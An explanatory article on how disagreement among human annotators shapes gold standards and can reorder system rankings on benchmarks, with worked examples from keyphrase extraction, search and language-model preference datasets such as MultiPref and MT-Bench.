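# How disagreement between human annotators over the gold standard can change the ranking of systems on a benchmark

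## Gold standards, scores and rankings

A benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare automatic systems such as search engines, translation programs or language models. For most benchmarks, human annotators read and label the test items, and their labels form the gold standard. Researchers score each system against the gold standard and rank the systems by score. Developers consult this ranking when they decide which methods to build on.

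Annotators who label the same items rarely give identical labels, so every ranking depends to some degree on who did the labelling. Different annotators might have lowered all the scores without changing the order of the systems, or they might have changed the order too. A change in order matters more to readers who use a benchmark to find out which system is better.

### One benchmark from start to finish

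Keyphrase extraction means picking out the few words and phrases that capture what a document is about. In 2010, SemEval, a workshop that runs shared tests of language software, held a keyphrase extraction contest, and *SemEval-2010 Task 5* (Kim, Medelyan and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked.

For the test, the organisers took 100 conference and workshop papers from the ACM Digital Library, 25 from each of four research areas. Each paper already had keyphrases from its authors. To get a second set of labels, the organisers hired 50 computer science students and gave each of them five papers to read. That is enough for about one student per paper across the whole collection, so the reader-assigned labels for most papers must reflect one student's judgement. The organisers told the students to choose only phrases that occur in the text, but 15% of the students' phrases do not, and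 nor do 19% of the authors' phrases. No system that extracts phrases from the text can find these.

Each system then returned a ranked list of 15 phrases for every paper. A program reduced all words to their stems, so that "networks" would match "network", and counted the phrases that exactly matched the gold standard.

A metric turns such counts into a score. Take a short paper on file sharing for which a reader wrote down five keyphrases: "peer-to-peer network", "distributed hash table", "load balancing", "routing" and "churn". A system returns ten phrases, and three of them are on the reader's list. Precision is the share of the system's phrases that are on the list, 3/10 = 0.3. Recall is the share of the list that the system found, 3/5 = 0.6. F1 combines the two in a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

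F1 = 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4

This score is called F1@10 because only the system's first ten phrases count. Doubling the number of matches and dividing by the sum of ten and the length of the reader's list gives the same result, here 6/15. Even a perfect system could score only 10/15, or 0.67, on this paper, because the reader wrote only five phrases and the system has to return ten. The score therefore depends partly on how many phrases the annotator wrote down.

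Exact matching is also harsh. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (2019) gives the example of a paper whose gold standard contains "approximate search" and "similarity search". A system that returns "approximate similarity search" gets no credit for it.

As a last step, Kim and colleagues added up the matches over all 100 papers and computed a single precision and recall from the totals. Many benchmarks instead compute a score for each item and take the mean. The winner among 19 teams, HUMB, returned 1,500 phrases, of which 408 matched a phrase from the authors or the readers, for an F1 of 27.5%. The next four teams all scored between 24.9% and 25.2%. On 1,500 phrases, four or five matches separated second place from fifth, so a little relabelling could have reordered them. Kim and colleagues also ranked the systems by the readers' labels alone and by the authors' labels alone, and the two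 orders differ.

Search benchmarks often score ranked lists of results with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Annotators grade the relevance of each result, say from 0 to 3. nDCG adds up these grades, discounting each one more the further down the list the result appears. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1, which the benchmark averages over queries.

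### Measuring how far annotators agree

Suppose two annotators accept or reject each of 100 candidate phrases. Both accept 20 of them, both reject 60, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects.

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 phrases, but 60 of those are phrases they both rejected. Overlap excludes these by dividing the number of items both annotators accept by the number at least one accepts, which here gives 20/40 = 0.5. Search researchers use overlap to compare judgments of which documents are relevant. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) describes a small search evaluation in which two students judged the results for each of 17 topics, with a mean overlap of 0.418.

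Cohen's κ (kappa) deals with the problem differently, by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each annotator here accepts 30% of the phrases. If they did so at random, both would accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both would reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for an expected agreement of 58%. κ is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

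A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Overlap and κ do not move together. Adding 900 phrases that both annotators reject leaves overlap at 0.5 but raises κ to 0.66, even though the annotators still disagree about the same phrases as before.

Computational linguists long treated a κ of about 0.67 as the threshold for a usable dataset. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, showed why this threshold is a poor guide for benchmarks. They assumed that items are either easy, so that annotators always agree on them, or hard, so that each annotator in effect flips a coin. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and both labels are equally common, κ is 0.8, well above the threshold. Yet up to 125 of those 900 items (the upper limit at 95% confidence) may be hard ones on which the annotators agreed by chance. If the benchmark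 keeps only the agreed items, two systems that do equally well on the easy items could differ by as many as 35 correct answers through luck. That figure comes from a deliberately loose inequality, and a tighter approximation gives about 16, still nearly 2% of the test.

Conversely, a dataset with a low κ can still contain a usable gold standard. In another of their cases, five annotators reach a κ of only about 0.64 on 1,000 items, but all five agree on 660 of them. Five annotators who are guessing seldom all choose the same label, so those 660 items contain at most 5% noise and would make a decent gold standard.

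Agreement figures also cannot show whether annotators agree because they have all misread the task in the same way. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and one described a team that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team raised its agreement by labelling whole exchanges instead of single sentences, but the labels no longer showed how often a lawyer repeated an insinuation. Repetition was part of what made the insinuation effective.

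### Why annotators disagree

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context. Annotators have different values and opinions, so two people who understand a message in the same way can still disagree over whether it is hateful. Items can be ambiguous, as jokes and political speeches often are, or can fit more than one label. Context matters because the same person may label an item differently on another day or when their attention slips.

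Annotation instructions can also cause disagreement. Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that leave the right label open from items that contain too little information for any label. Better guidelines solve the first problem but not the second. Their categories also include cases in which the label is wrong because of who gave it, for example when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

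Some of the apparent disagreement between annotators may be each annotator's own inconsistency. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own earlier label 74% of the time, not much more than the 67% of the time they matched one another's. Both rates would presumably be higher on ordinary items, because the study chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

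Not every disagreement between annotators is a mistake. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines a mistake as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misunderstood instruction, and legitimate variation as different labels that are all valid. On this view, the label alone is not enough to tell the two apart. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators therefore wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, and in a second round they judged whether the labels were valid.

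Annotator error is hard to separate from other kinds of disagreement. In *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), which examines disagreements over how to classify names in text, annotator error accounts for 10.5% of the disagreements in the English sample, 41.5% in the Danish and 67.2% in the Bavarian. Some of that spread may come from differences in how the disagreements were categorised. When the supermarket chain Edeka appears as a destination, a disagreement between "location" and "organisation" counts as an error in the Bavarian data, but in the English data it would more likely count as a change in the guidelines. Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers sort items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their agreement (κ) was 0.47 on one of the four tasks and 0.02 on another.

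Researchers also disagree about what a benchmark should do with contested items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would exclude them from the test, because nobody can yet say what the correct label is and comparing systems on them is unfair. Basile and colleagues object that this discards information and hides what the task is really like. A ranking on the agreed items alone has a clear meaning, but it covers only the part of the task that people find easy.

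*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) divides the causes of disagreement into random and systematic ones, a division that matters more for rankings. Random slips favor different systems on different items, so their effect shrinks over enough items. A systematic preference recurs on item after item, so a system whose outputs happen to match it keeps its advantage even on a larger test.

### Two systems change places

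An invented example shows the effect of such a preference. Two annotators each write five keyphrases for each of three papers. Annotator 1 prefers broad terms such as "machine translation", and annotator 2 prefers specific ones such as "beam search". They share two phrases on every paper, so their overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. System A favours broad terms, and system B returns a mixture. Their F1@10 scores are as follows.

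| Paper | System A, annotator 1 | System B, annotator 1 | System A, annotator 2 | System B, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

System A averages 0.44 against annotator 1's labels and ranks above System B, which averages 0.36. With annotator 2's labels, the ranking reverses because System A drops to 0.27 while System B still averages 0.36. The systems' outputs are the same in both cases, and neither annotator made a mistake. System A's score fell because its matches had depended on annotator 1's preferences.

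Suppose annotator 3 also shares two phrases per paper with annotator 1, so their overlap is again 0.25. If each system finds one fewer phrase on every paper by annotator 3's labels than by annotator 1's, the averages drop to 0.31 for System A and 0.22 for System B, and System A stays ahead. Annotators 2 and 3 disagree with annotator 1 to the same extent, but only annotator 2's labels reverse the ranking.

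Overlap and κ measure agreement on individual labels or scores (the item level), but a ranking depends on the systems' average scores (the system level). *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) reports agreement at both levels on a benchmark for systems that write long answers to scientific questions. A language model scored the answers, and five human experts ranked answers from six systems by preference. The two were compared with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.25 on single questions and 0.40 on the systems' averages. It rose to 0.36 and 0.60 when only the cases on which the experts agreed with one another were kept. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which would explain why τ is higher at the system level in both cases. However, six systems make only 15 pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order moves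 the system-level τ by 0.13.

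## When a change of annotators swaps two systems

In the invented example above, annotator 3's labels lowered both systems' scores by the same amount, so System A stayed ahead. Annotator 2's labels lowered only System A's score, by enough to put System B ahead.

### The arithmetic of a swap

Write s_i(g) for the average score of system i against gold standard g. If a gold standard h from other annotators replaces g, the group shift of system i is

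d_i = s_i(h) − s_i(g)

and System A's lead over System B becomes

s_A(h) − s_B(h) = [s_A(g) − s_B(g)] + (d_A − d_B)

Any part of the shift that the two systems share cancels in the last bracket. The systems swap only if d_A − d_B has the opposite sign to the old lead and is larger in magnitude. If both scores fall by thirty points, the order stays the same. Systems half a point apart can swap even when each score shifts by less than a point.

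In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) measured these quantities on a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators, A and B, had independently labelled nearly every text, and the benchmark's gold standard came from their labels. Expert reviewers had relabelled about a tenth of the texts from scratch. The data included no model outputs, so the researchers treated A's and B's labels as the outputs of two systems and scored both against the benchmark's gold standard and against the experts' labels. The table gives the results for three of the languages, in F1 points out of 100.

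| Language | A's lead, benchmark's gold standard | Shift of A | Shift of B | A's lead, reviewers' gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.97 | −7.55 | −2.28 | −1.30 |
| Chinese | 1.75 | −7.06 | −6.04 | 0.73 |
| Polish | −1.46 | −3.61 | −2.25 | −2.82 |

When the annotators change, A's score falls by about seven points in both Hindi and Chinese. In Chinese, B's score falls almost as much, so A stays ahead. In Hindi, A led by 3.97 points, but its score falls 5.27 points more than B's, so B moves ahead. In Polish, B was already ahead, and the change widens its lead.

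The evidence for the difference in Hindi is stronger than the evidence for the swap. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.64 to 8.05 points, but B's new lead of 1.30 points is small enough to be due to chance.

The cause was a default in the process that assembled the labels. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the process kept A's version in 98.7% of cases, so the gold standard was partly a copy of A's labels. No real system would have its output copied into the gold standard, so the shifts for real systems could be smaller. But a system that happened to mark the beginnings and ends of names the way A did would still gain from this default.

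Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, makes the same distinction between shifts that all scores share and shifts that reorder them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English. Differences in the models' strictness account for 4.8% of the variance in the ratings, and disagreements about which requests are better account for 9.5%. Only these disagreements can reorder the requests. The reliability coefficient for rankings therefore ignores strictness and is 0.74 for a single rating, while the coefficient for absolute scores includes strictness and is 0.67. So the same labels can be more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring how good each one is.

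### Random and systematic disagreement

Both random slips and systematic preferences can make two systems' shifts differ, but a larger test affects them differently. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) deals with purely random noise, which favours no particular system. Suppose that relabelling changes the difference between two systems on one item by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 points. Over N items, d_A − d_B then has a standard deviation of 30/√N, which is 3 points for 100 items and 1 point for 900.

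Now suppose the new annotators also favor System B by 3 points on average, and System A led by 2 points on the old labels. If the random part follows a normal distribution, the chances of a swap are as follows.

| Items | Random disagreement only | Random disagreement plus the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 63% |
| 900 | 2% | 84% |
| 3,600 | under 0.01% | 98% |

A larger test set reduces the noise that sometimes hid the preference, so the first kind of swap becomes rare and the second kind nearly certain.

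Whether a preference counts as random also depends on how many people share the labelling. If one annotator labels the whole test, that person's taste for broad terms affects every item. In the SemEval contest each student labelled only five papers, so one student's taste could affect at most a twentieth of the test, and different students' tastes could cancel out. A taste shared by most students would remain however many took part. In Kishore's simulation, adding raters helps more than repeating one, where five runs of the same model with the same instructions raise the ranking coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run each of three models raises it to 0.87.

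Random errors do not leave the scores untouched. For systems that sort items into c classes, Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the exact effect. If a share η of the labels is wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely, a system whose true error rate is R has an expected error rate of

R′ = R × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, systems with true error rates of 10% and 20% will have measured error rates of 18% and 26%. The better system loses 8 points and the worse one loses 6, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. However, the order cannot change on a large enough test as long as the right label remains more common than any wrong one.

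Toner and Storkey also prove that no other pattern of label errors guarantees this for every set of systems. In one of their experiments, 42% of the labels were wrong, and each class tended to be mislabelled as one particular other class. The decision tree (a simple kind of classifier) that scored best on these labels was 18% less accurate than the best one available. A ranking can still hold without the guarantee. When they used faulty labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results were about as good as with correct labels in 93% of their settings, many of which had uneven errors.

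Errors that are more common on some items than on others are also harmless if they are unrelated to where each system succeeds. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates what happens when they are related, using a simulated drug trial in which annotators record side effects. The true effect of the drug is 1.0. An annotator who makes random errors produces an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator makes fewer errors but misses side effects mainly among the treated patients, and the estimate drops to 0.37. A third misses them mainly among the untreated patients and produces an estimate of 1.43. The two groups of patients correspond to two systems on a benchmark, so an annotator who makes a few errors that all count against one system can distort the ranking more than an annotator who makes many errors at random.

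### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two language-model answers to the same prompt. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four people from a pool of 227 annotators gave their preference for each comparison: two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset to rank six language models twice, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowd workers'.

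Jha kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels (τ = 1).

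If a tie counts as half a win and every disagreement in one model's comparisons went against that model, its win rate would fall by about 16 points (9.2 plus half of 14.4). The shifts that Jha measured had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out.

Some of the opposite verdicts may also be due to chance, even though both groups were unanimous. When two answers are equally good and everyone guesses, two experts will sometimes agree with each other, and so will two crowd workers. When both pairs agree, they will pick opposite winners half the time. If 18% of the 2,885 comparisons were of this kind, they would account for the whole 9.2%.

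Jha found the same pattern on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from six chatbots and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, as expert judges. The researchers also judged some of the answers themselves. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the researchers and the recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. The six chatbots again ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

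On MT-Bench this is less surprising, because the chatbots differed so much in quality. When GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten, its own averaged 8.99, GPT-3.5's averaged 7.94, and those of LLaMA-13B, a model not trained as an assistant, averaged 2.61. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on about 70% of votes when the two chatbots were closely matched and on nearly all votes when they were very unequal.

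The expert and crowd rankings on MultiPref are identical only when comparisons that split a group are left out. Two annotators who disagree have no majority, so using all the comparisons requires a rule for breaking ties. Under one such rule, Jha's τ between the two rankings dropped to 0.47, which means that four of the 15 pairs formed by the six models were in opposite orders. Nearly three quarters of MultiPref's comparisons split at least one group, so the rule has a lot of influence on the rankings. The drop could partly reflect real differences between experts and crowd workers on close comparisons, but it could also partly come from the rule itself, much as the default in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' benchmark favoured annotator A.

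A similar problem can arise with a single annotator. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators often find two labels equally reasonable but have to pick one, and that people and language models may pick differently. They compared five language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. When they selected a judge by the usual check against human labels, it performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases.

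Jha also found that all three language-model judges in the study, including one from a different vendor, agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the reverse on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated. The language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on which quality of the summaries was rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Developers who replace annotators with a language model may therefore be choosing one group's preferences over another's, and they cannot tell which without checking.

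### How lucky was the identical order?

Jha argues that the unchanged ranking on MultiPref is weak evidence, because a swap could easily have happened. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. If the shifts of two models are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single shift. Jha puts it at 2.6 points (the rounded figure of 1.9 would give 2.7). The two models swap if the difference exceeds 0.8 points in the direction that favours the lower one. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability of this is

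Φ(−0.8/2.6) = Φ(−0.31) ≈ 0.38

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. A gap of 0.8 points thus survives a change of annotators only 62% of the time.

Jha used a bootstrap on the whole leaderboard, repeatedly drawing a new set of comparisons at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again. At least one of the six models changed place in 28% of the draws. Jha estimates that, with shifts of the same size, the chance of at least one change would be 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty.

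The chance of at least one swap rises so steeply because a longer leaderboard has more neighbouring pairs, and the scores in each pair are closer together. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figures as Jha's. If n models are spread evenly over 20 points, the gap between neighbours is 20/(n − 1) points, and each neighbouring pair swaps with probability p = Φ(−gap/2.6). If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1).

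| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given neighbouring pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Even when at least one swap is almost certain, most pairs of models can keep their order. With twenty models, this calculation implies that about 13 of the 190 pairs would change order, for a τ of about 0.86. A swap between fourteenth and fifteenth place may matter to someone whose own model is in fourteenth place, but not to someone who only wants to know the best model.

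### How far to trust the estimate

Even spacing is the best case for a stable ranking. Any other spacing over the same range puts some neighbours closer together, which by the formula above makes them more likely to swap. Scores on real leaderboards do bunch together. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 language-model benchmarks and found that in 12 of them several models shared the leading tier, meaning that their scores could not reliably separate them. In search, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports two systems less than 0.001 nDCG apart that swap in over 40% of bootstrap draws, whether the labels come from people or from a language model.

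On MultiPref's own leaderboard, the normal calculation gave the closest pair of models a 38% chance of swapping, but the bootstrap gave a 28% chance of any change in the order of the six models. The two methods cannot both be right about the same risk, because the chance of any change must be at least as large as the chance of one particular swap.

The fixed range, by contrast, overstates the chance of a swap, because new models often extend a leaderboard at the top instead of filling the gaps. If neighbouring models stayed 4 points apart as more joined, the chance of at least one swap would be 0.44 with ten models and 0.70 with twenty.

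The shifts of different models are not independent, for at least two reasons. First, every comparison that one model wins, another loses, so the average win rate stays at 50% and the shifts must roughly add up to zero. This rules out a shift common to all models and makes swaps slightly more likely than Jha's calculation implies.

The other is that related models tend to answer in similar ways, so a change of annotators may raise or lower their scores together. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, when results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation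 is that whatever makes a voter like or dislike one version also applies to the other, so it cancels out in a direct comparison. For versions of the same model, Bakshi and colleagues estimate that these influences have a correlation of at least 0.47. Their data concern single votes, not changes of annotator group, but if group shifts had the same correlation, the standard deviation of 2.6 points would fall to 1.9, and the chance that a 2-point gap reverses would fall from 22% to 15%.

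The normal distribution is a reasonable guess for the random part of a shift, which averages over hundreds of comparisons. It is more doubtful for the systematic part, because one model with an unusual style, such as very long answers, could have a large shift while the others hardly move. The standard deviation is also estimated from only six models. Even if their shifts follow a normal distribution, six values are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 1.2 to 4.7 points. Over that range, the simple calculation above gives a chance of a swap among ten models between 0.55 and 0.98.

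### Separating group differences from noise

The 1.9 points also mix two things. Experts and crowd workers may prefer different models, but any two sets of annotators would produce some shift, even if both sets were experts. When the two parts are independent, their variances add up:

(measured shift)² = (real group difference)² + (noise)²

where each term stands for a standard deviation. Only the first part on the right would persist on a much larger test.

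The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the noise. If the six models appear equally often in the 2,885 comparisons, each takes part in about 960. If every disagreement between the groups were equally likely to favour either answer, chance alone would shift the win rates with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If Jha measured the 1.9 points on these same comparisons, a real difference between experts and crowd workers would account for about 1.5 points (√(1.9² − 1.2²)). With six models, this is only a hint that the groups favour different models.

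A comparison within one group would give a firmer answer. MultiPref has two experts for every comparison, so a researcher could pick one of them at random each time, rank the models by the chosen labels, and rank them again by the other expert's labels. Differences between groups can't cause shifts between these two rankings, because both use only expert labels. If the shifts are as large as those between one expert and one crowd worker, the choice of group makes no detectable difference. The test has to include comparisons on which the experts disagreed, because the two experts always agree on Jha's 2,885 comparisons and the two rankings would necessarily be identical.

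*GRASP* (2023), a method for studying disagreement between groups of annotators, adds a significance test. It randomly shuffles annotators between the groups many times and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Zheng and colleagues published agreement figures for MT-Bench within and between the groups. On the first question of each conversation, two recruited experts gave the same verdict 63% of the time, a recruited expert and a researcher 65%, and two researchers 69%, though the last figure comes from only 49 votes. The experts therefore disagreed with the researchers no more often than with other experts. Most of the differences Jha counted between these groups are probably ordinary differences between individuals.

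Replacing human labels with a language model's can also mainly swap systems that are nearly tied. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation* ranked 11 search systems on each of four benchmarks, once with human relevance labels and once with a language model's. Of the pairs of systems that the two sets of labels ordered differently, 74% were too close for the human labels alone to show which system was better. Across the four benchmarks, the two rankings differed in a way that mattered on only 7 of 220 pairs.

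In SummEval, by contrast, noise cannot explain the disagreement between crowd workers and experts, since each group agreed well enough within itself. Narayanan compared each annotator's ratings with the average of the rest of their group, and the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.63 for the crowd workers and between 0.60 and 0.93 for the experts. The correlation between the two groups' averages was at most 0.07.

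Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which of the 16 systems had written the summary. It was between 18% and 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowd workers, no more than chance would produce. Another 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd workers' ratings depended on which news article the summary was about. The crowd workers' agreement with one another therefore had little to do with the systems, and a ranking by their scores would be close to arbitrary. The contrast between the groups may result as much from the procedure as from expertise, because the experts worked in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second, while the crowd workers had a single anonymous round.

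## How authors and readers label the same text differently

The experts and crowd workers on MultiPref all judged answers that somebody else had written. On other benchmarks, one group of annotators wrote the texts themselves. Authors know what they meant, so their labels can contain information that readers can't get from the text. A system that sees only the text also lacks this information, so its score may depend on whether authors or readers supplied the gold standard.

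### How authors, readers and indexers choose keyphrases

Most authors write a short list of keyphrases for their paper. They know what the paper contributes and who should find it. They may also pick terms to attract readers, but this is hard to demonstrate because authors do not record why they chose a phrase.

There is better evidence that authors follow the habits of their field. *Coherent Keyphrase Extraction via Web Mining* (Turney, 2003) tested the keyphrase extraction program Kea with and without counts of how often authors had chosen a phrase as a keyphrase in 1,300 computer science papers. With the counts, Kea matched more of the authors' keyphrases on 500 other computer science papers but fewer on 580 physics papers. Authors therefore seem to prefer phrases that their colleagues use, and a reader from outside the field cannot tell from the text which phrases those are.

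Readers who annotate for a benchmark mostly pick phrases from the text. Professional indexers, who assign search terms for a library or database, try to give every document on a topic the same term, even when the term does not appear in the document. Some indexers choose from a fixed list, called a controlled vocabulary.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Keyphrase Extraction Models* (Gallina, Boudin and Daille, 2020) compared nine datasets, and the figures partly reflect the annotators' habits.

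| Dataset | Text | Annotators | Keyphrases per document | Share absent from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | full articles | authors | 5.4 | 16.9% |
| ACM | full articles | authors | 5.3 | 16.3% |
| SemEval-2010 | full articles | authors and readers | 14.7 | 19.7% |
| Inspec | abstracts | indexers | 9.8 | 22.4% |
| WWW | abstracts | authors | 4.8 | 52.0% |
| KP20k | abstracts | authors | 5.3 | 42.6% |
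| DUC-2001 | news | readers | 8.1 | 3.7% |
| KPCrowd | news | readers | 46.2 | 11.2% |
| KPTimes | news | indexers | 5.0 | 54.7% |

The two datasets that only readers labelled have the lowest shares of keyphrases absent from the text, and KPTimes, which indexers labelled, has the highest. But the choice of text matters as much as who labels it. About 17% of authors' keyphrases are absent from full articles, compared with 43% to 52% from abstracts. Authors choose keyphrases to describe the whole paper, so many of them don't appear in the text when a benchmark gives systems only the abstract.

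Indexers sometimes stay closer to the text than authors do. On Inspec's abstracts, only 22% of the indexers' phrases are absent from the text, about half the rate for authors' phrases on abstracts. Inspec's indexers supplied free terms as well as terms from a controlled vocabulary, which may partly explain the difference from KPTimes.

### Two lists for the same papers

The SemEval-2010 contest allows a fairer comparison because authors and students labelled the same papers. Gallina and colleagues found that 24% of the authors' keyphrases and 17.5% of the students' were absent from the text. The organisers reported slightly lower shares, 19% and 15%, perhaps because they processed the text differently, but they also found a higher share for authors.

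The gap is modest, given that only the students had instructions to stay within the text. Some phrases in both lists may count as absent only because the conversion from PDF damaged the text. For instance, the organisers' method for rejoining words split across lines could delete hyphens that belonged in the text.

The lists differ much more in length and content. Authors supplied 387 keyphrases for the 100 test papers, about four per paper, and students supplied 1,217, about twelve per paper. According to Kim's *Task 5*, the slides presenting the contest, students could list up to 15 phrases per paper. The organisers expected them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each paper.

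Only 125 of the authors' 387 keyphrases exactly match one of the students'. The overlap is therefore

125 / (387 + 1,217 − 125) = 0.08

The overlap is low partly because the students' lists were three times as long as the authors'. Even if the students had listed every phrase the authors chose, the overlap would have been only 387/1,217 = 0.32. But the students still missed the exact form of two thirds of the authors' phrases, despite their longer lists.

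Kim and colleagues also report that the students' lists covered 77.8% of the authors' keyphrases. The two figures cannot both refer to exact matches, and the size of the merged gold standard supports the lower one. Merging 387 and 1,217 phrases and removing 125 duplicates leaves 1,479, three fewer than the organisers' combined list of 1,482. The 77.8% may include near matches, such as phrases that share a word.

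The organisers used this combined list for the official ranking. Students contributed 1,217 of its 1,482 phrases, and the other 265 (18%) came from authors alone. A system could therefore rank well while finding few of the phrases that only authors chose.

### One concept under many names

Authors who agree on a paper's topic may still name it differently. Gallina and colleagues searched the author-assigned keyphrases in KP20k, a collection of more than half a million abstracts, for ways of writing "artificial neural network". They found dozens, including "neural network", "neural network (nns)", "neural net", "artificial neural net" and "nn".

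Under exact matching, a system that returns "artificial neural network" gets no credit if the author wrote "neural net". Reducing words to their stems does not help, since "net" and "network" have different stems. Gallina and colleagues add that such inconsistency makes it harder to train a system, because papers on the same topic come with different keyphrases.

Merging authors' and readers' lists does not remove the problem. *Automatic keyphrase extraction from scientific articles* (Kim, Medelyan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a paper on finding services in computer networks, whose combined gold standard of 19 phrases included "DHT". One system returned the full form, "distributed hash table", but got no credit for it and matched six phrases in all. The contest did accept some rewordings, such as "school policy" for "policy of school", and a committee decided the borderline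 cases.

Many researchers now clean up the gold standard before scoring systems against it. In *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation*, Boudin and Aizawa (2025) examined 50 keyphrase generation models and found this practice in the papers for at least 30 of them. A common method is to delete abbreviations in brackets, which turns "neural network (nns)" into "neural network" but leaves "neural net" and "nn" unchanged.

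When Boudin and Aizawa rescored three models on KP20k, this clean-up raised F1 for keyphrases that occur in the text by 2.2 points, or by 3.5 points if only each model's first five phrases counted. On the first metric, a leading model from 2019 and one from 2024 are only 3.1 points apart. A model whose developers cleaned up the gold standard can therefore appear years ahead of one whose developers did not.

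When one team scores all the systems in the same way, variant names can change the ranking only if they lower some systems' scores more than others'. That could happen if one system has learned from authors' lists which forms authors prefer and another copies the form used in the text.

### Are authors' lists a good benchmark?

When the keyphrase extraction programs Kea and GenEx returned five phrases per document, an average of only 0.9 to 1.5 matched the author's keyphrases. Turney called such figures misleadingly low, because authors list only a few of the phrases that would suit a document.

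Readers' ratings supported this. In an earlier study, 205 people rated 1,869 phrases that GenEx extracted from web pages. They called 62% good and 18% bad and left 20% unrated. Turney counted the unrated phrases as acceptable, for a total of about 80%. Among the rated phrases alone, 78% were good. Turney also cited research in which readers generally approved of authors' keyphrases, and pointed out that authors' lists cost far less than new ratings.

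This is a good argument that authors' lists understate the quality of systems. But they might understate some systems more than others, and so rank them incorrectly. Turney could check this with only one pair of systems, Kea and GenEx, which matched authors' keyphrases about equally often and received about equal ratings from readers. A tie on both measures is reassuring, but it cannot show whether authors' lists would rank a better system above a worse one.

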